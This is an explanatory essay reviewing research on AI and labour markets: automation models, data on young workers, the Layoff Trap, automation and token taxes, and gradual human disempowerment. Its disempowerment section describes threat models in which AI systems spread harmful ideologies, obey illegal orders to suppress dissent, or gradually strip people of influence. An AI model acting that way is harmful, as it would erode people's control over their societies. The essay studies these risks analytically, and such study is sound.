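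This is more convincing for medicine than for chess. A patient mainly wants to get better, but a chess fan wants to see what a person can do, which a program can't show however much computing power it has. If buyers keep spending a fixed share of their income on such work, wages can grow with the economy. In the earlier example, 5 percent of a $300 trillion economy would pay for $15 trillion of human work, and that sum would rise as output grew. The main uncertainty is whether rich buyers would spend that much on other people's company and performances once AI offered cheaper alternatives.

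Each worker's pay would also depend on how many others wanted the same jobs. If accountants and engineers all retrained as waiters, waiters would earn less, at least at first.

### Gradual and sudden displacement

An AI system can displace people from a job without being better at it than they are. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind, 2026) models firms as teams whose output depends on the members' skills and how well they coordinate. Its example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse, so a balanced team averages 5 at both. Firms can run any number of copies of an AI system at a fixed cost per copy.

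In this model, wages can fall a long way before anyone loses a job. When AI is about as capable as the average person working alone, all fourteen people stay employed, but the coders' and writers' wage falls from 4.15 to 2.90 times the cost of running one AI copy. The extra AI copies increase supply, which lowers the price of what everyone produces. When AI surpasses everyone at coding and writing but coordinates no better than before, the coders' and writers' wage falls to 0.39 times that cost. Coordinators earn slightly more, at 0.48 times, because they can manage the AI copies.

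To compare gradual and sudden job losses, Imas and colleagues suppose that people can earn as much elsewhere as an AI copy costs to run. In one case, where AI and people work in the same firm, the firm steadily replaces all its coders and writers as AI's task skills rise from 3 to about 3.3.

In the other case, people and AI work in separate firms. AI's task skills stay at 4, below the human team's average of 5, and only its coordination improves. Better coordination lets AI firms grow larger and produce more per copy. All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85. AI firms can then undercut the human ones, and all twelve people lose their jobs at once, which no one could have predicted from employment figures.

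The jump is so sharp partly because the human firms in the example are identical. Real firms have different costs and loyal customers, so they would not all close at once. AI agents are also still poor at working together. Imas and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found that teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks, often because they lost information when handing work to each other. But if their teamwork improves quickly, past employment trends will be a poor guide to future employment.

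### What has happened to young workers

AI cannot yet do every job, so current data can't test these theories of full automation, but the data can show whether AI is already displacing people. The most worrying evidence concerns workers at the start of their careers.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP to compare employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with different exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest. A year earlier, the gap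 was 15 percent.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and firms seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. One would expect all of this if AI were replacing junior staff. Base pay has changed little so far, whereas wages fall first in the example of Imas and colleagues.

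Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it appeared before many people used AI. It is also larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys.

Remote work could be another cause of the fall in junior hiring. New staff are harder to supervise and train from a distance, so firms may prefer experienced people for remote jobs. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. But the same occupations tend to score highly on both. When Lambert and Schindler estimated the two effects together, the effect of remote work remained, while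 the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Remote work could explain as much as 64 percent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Federal Reserve research reported by Fortune (2026). The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but he found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI (Temple University, 2026).

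Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap they found remains after controlling for remote work and interest rates. The two findings may be compatible, because they measure different things over different periods. Junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, as the economist David Deming notes in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), so AI can't have started the decline. But *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reports that with added controls the ADP data show no notable decline among entry-level workers until 2024, when AI was much more capable. Remote work or high interest rates could have started the fall in junior hiring, and AI could have prolonged it.

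The effects of remote work and AI may also be hard to separate, even in principle. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work split junior jobs into digital pieces that AI could then take over. If so, a study that controls for remote work could also remove part of AI's effect.

The unemployment figures are less alarming than the ADP gap. The rate for recent American graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), cited in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026), found no significant increase relative to other workers. Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed occupations. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause. Across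 all ages, SIEPR finds that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed.

These figures are consistent with the 19 percent gap. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, so employment in the exposed occupation falls but unemployment doesn't rise. She may still earn less than she would have as a programmer, so unemployment is a poor measure of what AI costs her.

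The figures also don't rule out larger effects later, since most firms still use AI for only a few tasks. Esposito and Zhang found no link between an industry's exposure to language models and its job gains or losses up to early 2026. Their model predicts no link when adoption is gradual, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect.

Rost and Stephany ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, and told some that the work was standardised and others that it required judgment and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and put slightly more weight on human oversight, by 0.15 points. This suggests that junior workers are at risk more because their tasks are simple than because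 they lack experience, although managers may not act as they say they will.

The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of both junior and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for junior staff. Rost and Stephany had instead predicted that demand for experienced staff would rise because firms would want them to supervise AI.

Junior workers have traditionally gained experience by doing the simple tasks that some managers would give to AI. A firm that stops training them saves money now and may hope to hire experienced people from its rivals later. If its rivals do the same, there will be fewer experienced people for any of them to hire.

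## Whether competition makes firms automate too much

A firm that replaces staff with AI may leave its rivals with fewer customers, because workers who lose their pay spend less, and with fewer trained people to hire. Some economists think side effects like these lead firms to automate too much.

### Too much for whom

Excess automation is automation beyond the level that would be best for a stated group. People often say that firms automate too much without naming the group, which makes the claim impossible to judge. Suppose every law firm in a town replaces half of its drafting staff with AI. The replaced drafters lose their wages, clients get cheaper contracts, and the firms' owners gain or lose depending on how far prices fall. The same amount of automation could be too much for the drafters and too little for the clients.

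Even owners may want less automation as a group than they choose individually. In the model in *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026), automation widens the gap between capital and labour, which makes a successful revolt more likely. A state that served only the owners would therefore have a reason to limit automation. It could also redistribute income or repress dissent. It prefers repression unless the threat of revolt is weak or the economy has very little capital, and repression leaves firms free to automate more.

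### The Layoff Trap

"The AI Layoff Trap" (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, March 2026) examines whether firms automate more than is good for their joint profits. In the model, N identical firms sell in one sector. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c before integration costs. Each further task is harder to automate, so once a firm has automated a fraction α of its tasks, integrating AI into the next one costs k × α.

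A displaced worker recovers a fraction η of her income from a new job or from benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income in the sector. Each automated task therefore costs the sector

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in lost sales. The firms share sales equally, so the one that automates keeps the whole saving but bears only ℓ/N of the loss. The fractions of tasks automated are

firm's own choice = (s − ℓ/N) / k

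best for all firms together = (s − ℓ) / k

gap = ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k.

In the paper's illustrative case, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, λ is 0.5 and η is 0.3. Suppose also that there are four firms, a worker costs $100 per task and k is $100. Automating a task saves a firm $70 before integration costs. The displaced worker is $70 poorer and would have spent half of that in the sector, so the sector's sales fall by $35. The firm loses $8.75 of this and its three rivals lose $26.25. Each firm keeps automating until integrating the next task would cost $61.25 ($70 minus its own $8.75 loss), which happens at 61 percent of tasks. Their joint profit would be highest at 35 percent, because together they bear the full $35 loss.

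Automating 35 percent of tasks raises profits by $6.13 per task, averaged over all tasks, while automating 61 percent raises them by only $2.68. Workers end up with about 76 percent of their original income at the lower level of automation and 57 percent at the higher level.

No firm can solve the problem of excess automation alone. If one firm cut its automation to 35 percent while the others stayed at 61 percent, it would lose $3.45 per task. A firm's best level of automation doesn't depend on what its rivals do, because their choices don't appear in the formula for it. Firms can foresee the problem and agree that it exists, yet still automate too much. If three of the four firms made a pact, they would settle on 44 percent, but each would gain by breaking the pact.

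More competition widens the gap. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it automates 35 percent, while firms in a very crowded market automate 70 percent.

However, easier integration can close the gap. If k fell from $100 to $35 in the example, automating everything would be best for the firms jointly, and they would choose it. In the paper's most extreme case, integration costs nothing, every firm replaces all its workers, and every firm earns less than if none had. But this requires ℓ to be larger than s, which happens under the same spending assumptions only if AI costs more than 65 percent of the wage.

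### Where the lost spending goes

In their basic model, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that owners spend none of their profits in the sector, that wages stay fixed, and that AI produces no more per task than a person does. They then relax these assumptions one at a time.

If owners spent half of their profits in the sector, firms in the example would automate 56 percent of tasks instead of 61, and the joint optimum would stay at 35 percent. If the wage fell to $80 and AI still cost $30, firms would automate 43 percent of tasks, and the joint optimum would be 22 percent. The gap narrows in both cases but doesn't close, and a lower wage also hurts the workers who earn it.

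Some critics doubt that spending would fall at all. According to Finviz, Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research argued that production generates income and that whoever receives it will probably spend it. Brian Albrecht argued similarly from basic economics in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, published in Economic Forces. Both were criticising a Citrini Research scenario in which AI sends the economy into a downward spiral, not the Layoff Trap.

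MacDonell's point is still relevant to the model, which covers a single sector and so ignores what owners and AI suppliers spend elsewhere. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that adding sectors would make the problem worse, because laid-off workers buy less from all of them. But owners and AI suppliers also buy from all of them, so adding sectors could make the problem better or worse. If owners save their profits instead, other companies can borrow the money and spend it on things like data centres. Total spending falls only if people want to save more than companies want to invest.

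The model has no central bank, which would normally respond to such a fall by cutting interest rates. The trap is therefore most plausible when layoffs come faster than policy can react, or when interest rates are already close to zero. Cutting rates may also be harder if full employment requires lower real wages and employers won't cut pay, because prices then have to rise.

The objection about prices is more damaging. In the basic model, firms produce and sell the same quantity however much they automate. When displaced workers spend less, the price falls until other customers buy what the workers no longer do. The revenue firms lose is a gain to those customers, but the paper's measure leaves it out because it counts only profits and workers' income. The model therefore shows that firms automate too much for their own good and their workers', but not that society loses overall. The case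 for a loss to society would be stronger if prices fell slowly, because goods would go unsold and firms would cut production.

Assuming that AI produces more per task than a person doesn't answer this objection. Each firm then automates even more to take customers from its rivals, but the jointly optimal level of automation stays the same because extra output only lowers the price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their monetary measure understates what people gain from having more to consume.

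They suggest testing this in industries such as customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, by checking whether profits fall as firms lay off large numbers of people. But profits could also fall because firms with the same AI tools undercut each other's prices. They say displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for the test. Tsoukalas has also warned that the paper does not predict an economic crash, according to NDTV's *AI Layoff Trap*.

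In a later model, *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), firms choose between using AI to replace workers and using it to help them, and the better choice depends on how much other firms' employees can spend. Expectations of automation can therefore be self-fulfilling. If firms expect each other to keep their staff, doing so may be more profitable, so a credible joint commitment could be enough to prevent excessive automation. In the Layoff Trap, automating is the better choice even for a firm that trusts its rivals to keep their staff.

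*The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds the skills workers lose when their employer automates. When all firms are alike, the results match those of a model in which displaced workers crowd each other out of new jobs. When firms differ, losing skills does more damage. Suppose one firm automates 20 percent of its tasks and an equally large one automates 60 percent, and each displaced worker's loss is proportional to her own employer's rate. The total loss is 25 percent higher than if each worker's loss depended on the average rate, because most displaced workers come from the firm that automates more, where each worker loses more.

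### Other reasons to automate too much

Other theories of excess automation don't depend on a fall in spending. They apply even to a firm with no competitors, and they imply different remedies.

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi (2025) argue that firms automate too quickly when displaced workers can't borrow. A worker who needs three years to move into a new occupation loses income now, while much of the benefit from automation comes later. Because she can't borrow against her future pay to spread the loss over her working life, she has to cut her spending sharply during those three years. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. Slower automation would help her, but so would a loan or wage insurance.

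Firms can also automate too much by targeting jobs that pay more than they need to. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day but would stay for $70, which is what she could earn elsewhere. Replacing her with a machine that costs $90 a day saves the firm $10 and costs her $30. The economy loses $20 a day, because it uses $90 of resources to free a worker whose time is worth $70. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who developed this argument, have also warned about "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much. A small productivity gain doesn't by itself make automation excessive, but it leaves little to offset the workers' losses.

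Taxes can also lead firms to choose machines over workers. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) estimates that the effective American tax rate is 25.5 percent on labour and 5 percent on software and equipment. Suppose, for simplicity, that a firm pays these rates on top of the pre-tax cost. A worker who costs $100 before tax then costs $125.50, and software that costs $110 before tax costs $115.50. The firm buys the software even though it uses $10 more of the economy's resources. This is perhaps the best-supported reason to think some automation is excessive, because it depends on tax law rather than on how laid-off workers will behave. The direct remedy is to tax labour and machines more equally.

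### The case that automation is too slow

In The Layoff Trap's model, firms automate too little, rather than too much, if displaced workers find better-paid jobs. Suppose these workers earn 20 percent more than before, so η is 1.2. Each automated task then adds $10 to the sector's sales, but the firm that automates it gets only $2.50. In the example, firms would automate 72.5 percent of tasks, when 80 percent would maximise their joint profit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

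Firms may also automate too slowly because innovators keep little of the value they create and because reorganising work is expensive. In some professions, licensing rules reserve tasks for people even where AI could do them well.

Faster automation is less attractive to people who have nothing but their work to sell. A reply to the Effective Altruism Forum post *in praise of job destruction* points out that jobs also give people who weren't born rich a way to share in the economy's wealth. Society could in principle automate quickly and compensate the people who lose their jobs, but firms don't promise that compensation when they automate.

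### Why the kind of tax matters

A Pigouvian tax equals the external cost of an action, so whoever takes the action bears its full cost. In The Layoff Trap, the external cost is the loss a firm imposes on its rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N), or $26.25 per automated task in the example. The tax reduces the share of tasks each firm automates from 61 percent to 35 percent.

A universal basic income gives everyone the same payment whether or not they have a job. It raises sales by the same amount however much a firm automates, so automating one more task is as profitable as before. A tax on profits also doesn't change how much firms automate in the model. If the government takes 30 percent of profits, a firm keeps 70 percent of what it gains from automating and bears 70 percent of what it loses, so the same choice is still the most profitable.

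Basic income is still useful despite these results, because it supports people who lose their jobs. Santens (2026), a basic income advocate, backs the automation tax in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All* but disputes the paper's treatment of basic income. He would exempt companies from the tax if they shared AI's gains, for example by lowering prices or offering a four-day week at full pay.

Retraining and wage insurance narrow the gap by replacing more of the lost income, but they don't reduce automation. If η rose from 0.3 to 0.6, firms in the example would automate 65 percent of tasks, slightly more than before. The joint optimum would also rise, to 50 percent, because each layoff would do less harm.

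The automation tax is politically difficult because firms would end up $5.74 per task worse off than with no tax if the government kept the revenue. They benefit only if the government returns enough of the money to them, which leaves less for displaced workers.

The automation to be taxed is also hard to measure. Payroll records show when a company lays off 500 people, but not when a start-up automates the work instead of hiring them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas hope that tax authorities could use payroll and purchasing records to estimate how much each firm automates. They also warn that one country's tax could push automation abroad.

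### Taxing tokens

A tax on AI use would not require counting missing workers. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write and that suppliers usually bill for. With a 10 percent tax, a supplier would owe ten cents for every dollar it charged for tokens. The tax would go to the country where the customer uses the model, so countries that import AI would also get revenue.

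But the same sentence can contain different numbers of tokens depending on the model and the language. A flat charge per token would therefore cost speakers of some languages more than others. Irwin and colleagues propose separate rates for different families of models.

Suppliers can also misreport their use, because outsiders don't see every token. Under Irwin and colleagues' plan, the cloud company that runs the model would check the reported count against its own records. If that failed, it would charge a rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system from inside. The plan relies on cloud companies to police their customers, although some own shares in those customers and others run their own models. It also needs a way to cover companies that run a model on their own computers, since there may be no sale to tax.

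The proposal would do little about the Layoff Trap. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, exempting businesses so as not to discourage investment. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay no token tax. Extending the tax to businesses would raise the cost of replacing workers, but it would also raise the cost of using AI to help them, since the tax on a token would be the same either way.

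### Public revenue when wages shrink

A token tax makes more sense as a source of public revenue. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* estimates that taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of American federal revenue. The top tenth of earners pay 76 percent of individual income tax, and AI may affect many of their jobs first. RAND compares displacing 10 percent of high earners to a recession, because revenue would fall while spending on benefits rose.

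RAND also modelled a loss of 10 percent of employment under extreme assumptions about re-employment and the price of AI. Freedom Bunker's *Robo-cession* (2026) gives the resulting changes in federal revenue, as a percentage of GDP:

| Price of AI | Displaced workers find new jobs | They find none |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly price | +1.0 | −1.3 |
| Close to cost | +0.7 | −1.6 |

Revenue differs by 2.3 points depending on whether people find new work, but by only 0.3 points depending on the price of AI. Cheap AI may still be riskier for public finances than the 0.3-point difference suggests. If nobody finds new work, RAND expects cheap AI to lower prices across the economy, which would make existing government debt harder to repay.

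Higher taxes on the remaining wages could not fill the gap for long. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

maximum revenue = b / (1 + εb),

where b is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable pay shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5 percent of GDP when labour gets 60 percent of income, and about 17 percent when it gets 20 percent.

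Korinek and Lockwood therefore favour taxing consumption as long as people still do most of the consuming, even if they no longer earn most of the income. The token tax follows this approach, which would stop working once AI systems both produce and use most of the economy's resources. If the owners of AI put $90 of every $100 they earned into more computers, a 20 percent tax on consumption would raise at most $2. The government would then have to tax the AI capital itself, and each dollar it took would leave less to invest in future growth. Irwin and colleagues want taxes on AI to start well before then, while governments still depend on their citizens' work and have a reason to look after them.

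## Whether people keep bargaining power when their work is not needed

Taxing AI while governments still depend on their citizens' work makes sense only if that dependence is part of why governments treat people well. Bargaining power is the ability to get good treatment because one can withhold something others need. Workers can strike, taxpayers can leave the country and soldiers can refuse to fire. Most people may have nothing left to withhold if AI does the work, generates the profits that governments tax and guards the state.

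Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies in this way, without AI ever seizing power suddenly. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent.
2. AI can replace most of what people supply.
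3. Competition penalises companies and governments that keep relying on people when AI is cheaper or better.
4. Votes, property and laws don't protect people for long once nobody needs their cooperation.

About 60 percent of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies therefore have to please roughly the same people they pay. Governments need people too, and even a dictator needs police officers who will turn up for work. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service.

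The premise about votes and laws is the easiest to doubt, because a person doesn't need a job to vote. But laws and election results depend on people to carry them out, and those people sometimes refuse illegal orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow to reverse political reforms. Commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, where an automated force might have obeyed, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even if elections continued, AI systems could write laws too complicated for voters or politicians to understand.

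### How one loss leads to another

Suppose AI takes over most office work in a country. The displaced workers ask the government to tax AI profits and pay them an income. If they succeed, they will depend for their living on a government that used to rely on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this solution to the economic problem gives the state leverage over its citizens.

The workers' resistance may also fail. AI companies have growing profits to spend on lobbying and advertising, and a government competing with foreign rivals has reasons of its own to let those companies expand. Culture can make resistance even harder. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology no matter how much it harmed people, and could find its most persuasive version far faster than human preachers or propagandists.

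In this account, people can lose bargaining power even if every AI system does what its operator asks. A company's system raises profits, a ministry's system collects taxes and a campaign's system wins votes. These systems are aligned with their operators but not with society. Better alignment with operators could even speed up the loss of bargaining power, because people delegate more to systems they trust.

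If people lose their bargaining power, their disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, they are richer than today but have little say over what the economy produces or what the state does. In the absolute case, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

Estimates of the danger differ widely. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AI as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out. His estimate is a personal judgment that no existing data could confirm or refute.

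### What oil does to governments

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future AI economy to states that get much of their revenue from oil or minerals rather than from their citizens' work. Such a state earns little by building schools or courts, because the revenue comes in whether or not its people are productive. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that depend on AI revenue to lose the incentive to invest in people for the same reason.

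*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. It reports that corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies approached oil's share in those two countries, the intelligence curse would be taking hold.

The analogy depends on the claim that oil harms democracy, which political scientists dispute. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil revenue can tax lightly and spend freely, which reduces demands for representation.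 They can also afford large security forces. Finally, oil wealth doesn't move people into the factory and service jobs that make organising easier.

But countries with oil may be undemocratic for other reasons. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore compared each country with its own past, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958, when it was already a major oil exporter.

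Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the long history obscures a change in who profited from oil. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980.

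Oil money probably helps existing autocrats survive, but the evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker. If the effect depends on who collects the money, it matters whether AI profits go to governments or stay with developers. A government that failed to tax the developers would still need its citizens' taxes, but would face companies with the resources of a state. Competition might also keep AI prices so low that nobody earns anything like oil profits, and most of the benefit would then go to AI's users.

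### Norway, Oman and Qatar

Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years, with honest officials and working courts, when it found large amounts of oil in 1969. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

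This is good news for the United States and Europe, which would already have elections, courts and a free press when an AI boom began. But Norway tests only whether such institutions survive when the government gains another source of income. Norwegians still do nearly all of the country's work, pay most of its taxes and serve in its army. No country has tested whether democracy survives when the government doesn't need its citizens for any of these things.

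Autocracies with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences largely to the threat of revolt. Oman's rulers had faced a long rebellion and built a welfare state partly to prevent another.

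Omanis could therefore pressure the government by rebelling, even when it had little need of their work. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect a rebellion early and suppress it with drones instead of soldiers.

Qatar is perhaps the closest parallel to an economy run by AI. Foreigners make up roughly nine-tenths of its residents and do almost all of the private-sector work. Citizens get free health care and well-paid government jobs, although they can't vote their rulers out. Until 2020, migrant workers needed their employer's permission to change jobs. Qatar needed the migrants' labour far more than the citizens', but treated the citizens much better. Workers who can't withhold their labour have little bargaining power even when it is needed, and people whose work isn't needed can still live well if the powerful have some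 other reason to look after them.

Qatar can easily afford its generosity, however, because it has only a few hundred thousand citizens. The ruling family also relies on those citizens' loyalty in a country where foreigners heavily outnumber them. Neither condition would hold for a government deciding how to treat 300 million unemployed people.

### Pensioners and children

Most societies already support large numbers of people who don't work. About half of Americans have no paid job, counting children and the retired, and most of them are not destitute. Rich countries spend about 8 percent of GDP on public pensions alone. This seriously weakens the claim that institutions look after people because they need their labour.

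Voting partly explains why people who don't work still receive public support. In the 2020 presidential election, about 76 percent of American citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24. But voting can't be the whole explanation, because children also receive support and can't vote anywhere. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2004) also found that democracies and non-democracies with similar incomes and age structures spend similar shares of GDP on pensions.

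The expectation that pupils will later work and pay taxes explains why a government would pay for schools, but not why it would pay for pensions or care for children who will never be able to work.

Family ties explain much more. Parents want schools and doctors for their children, and workers want their own parents to have an income. Workers also expect to grow old, so promises to pensioners cover them too. In all these cases, people with bargaining power use it on behalf of people without any.

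The treatment of severely disabled people shows what can happen when that support is too weak. Nazi Germany killed about 70,000 patients in gas chambers in 1940 and 1941, and its officials counted the money saved on their care. Protests by relatives and clergy helped bring about an official halt in August 1941, when the government needed public support for the war. Doctors kept killing patients by other means afterward.

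The premise therefore needs to be narrower. People can be safe without being economically useful, but today almost everyone who isn't useful used to be, will be, or is related to someone who is. If AI made nearly everyone's work unnecessary at once, most people's relatives would have as little bargaining power as they do. Voting and compassion would remain, but nobody knows how well they would protect people on their own.

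### Whether owning shares would protect people

People who lose their wages could live on investments instead. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2025) accepts that humanity could become a class of wealthy owners living off AI's output, but argues against relying on that outcome. Kulveit and colleagues summarise the essay's main historical example, the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs whose businesses grew faster than its rents.

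Suppose a woman's savings grow by 5 percent a year while the economy grows by 20 percent. After twenty years she is more than two and a half times as rich, but her share of the economy's wealth has fallen by 93 percent. She can buy more, but she has far less influence over what companies build or whom politicians listen to.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect this gap between large and small owners to keep widening. In the past, they argue, extra capital lost value without more workers to use it, because a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. If robots can use the hammers, returns needn't fall, and this limit on inequality disappears. This argument holds whether wages collapse or only stop growing while output rises.

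Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States they give these figures:

| What is measured | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Publicly traded shares | well over 0.9 |

If all income came from capital, income would be at least as unequal as wealth is now. It would probably be more unequal, because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, and a modest house contributes nothing to an AI boom. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022.

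Small differences then compound. Suppose two people each inherit $1 million. One earns 8 percent a year and reinvests all of it, while the other earns 5 percent and spends enough that her fortune grows by 2 percent a year. After a century, the first family has about $2.2 billion and the second about $7 million. The second family is still comfortable, so extreme inequality doesn't have to mean poverty, but the first family could outbid it for any piece of land.

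In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht found it hard to separate the parts of Trammell and Patel's argument, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Wear matters because owners can build their wealth only with the income left after replacing old machines. A robot that costs $100, and each year earns $30 and loses $20 of its value, leaves its owner $10 to reinvest. If earnings fell to $20, the owner's fortune would stop growing.

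A government could spread ownership by giving every citizen shares. Russia tried this in 1992 with vouchers that people could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply. Within a few years, a small group had gained control of the most valuable companies, partly through insider deals.

A fund that nobody can sell avoids this problem, but a government can still cut its payments. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor halved the payment to about $1,000 to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Alaskans still get a dividend because they elect politicians who pay it. A shareholder who has lost all political influence would have no such protection, although large owners might defend her property rights to protect their own.

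National funds also do nothing for people in countries with little capital. Poor countries have been able to catch up by combining imported machines with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or stop once labour no longer matters. They conclude that a steeply progressive global tax on capital is essentially the only way to limit inequality. Such a tax would require governments willing to tax the powerful for everyone else's benefit, and Drago and Laine doubt that such governments will exist.

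### Giving everyone an AI representative

If AI can do the work of a lobbyist or lawyer, everyone could have one. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with an automated economy. A delegate could read every bill before parliament, warn a voter about any that would cut her income, and coordinate with millions of other delegates. Ordinary people lose many political battles because organising is expensive, so delegates could help them a great deal.

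But a skilled delegate isn't enough to give people bargaining power, because they also need something to withhold. A tenant with a good lawyer can still lose her home if the law gives her no rights and she has nowhere else to go. Rich people and companies could also buy better delegates, or more of them. Delegates would therefore be most useful while people's votes still count, when they could help people win rights that are hard to take away.

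Developers could also build AI police and soldiers that refuse illegal orders, as the commandos in Moscow refused to attack. This would replace a check that automation removes. The people buying these systems may not want that feature, so legislators would have to require it before the systems became widespread.

### Acting while people still have power

Most citizens of democracies still have jobs and votes, so they could demand protection now. Governments can also move quickly when people suddenly lose their incomes. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a relief package that included payments of $1,200 to most adults. Gradual job losses may create less urgency, though, and in 2020 most people expected the economy to need those workers again within months.

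Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI would mostly delay people's loss of influence. Companies will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind one that doesn't. The world's most powerful economies could then be the ones where people have the least influence.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that keep reacting to visible crises and so lose the ability to plan ahead. Without safeguards, they pass a point of no return in 15 to 20 years. This takes 25 to 35 years if procedures let people contest decisions and important problems are guaranteed a minimum level of attention. These time spans depend on numbers chosen for the simulation, so they are not forecasts.

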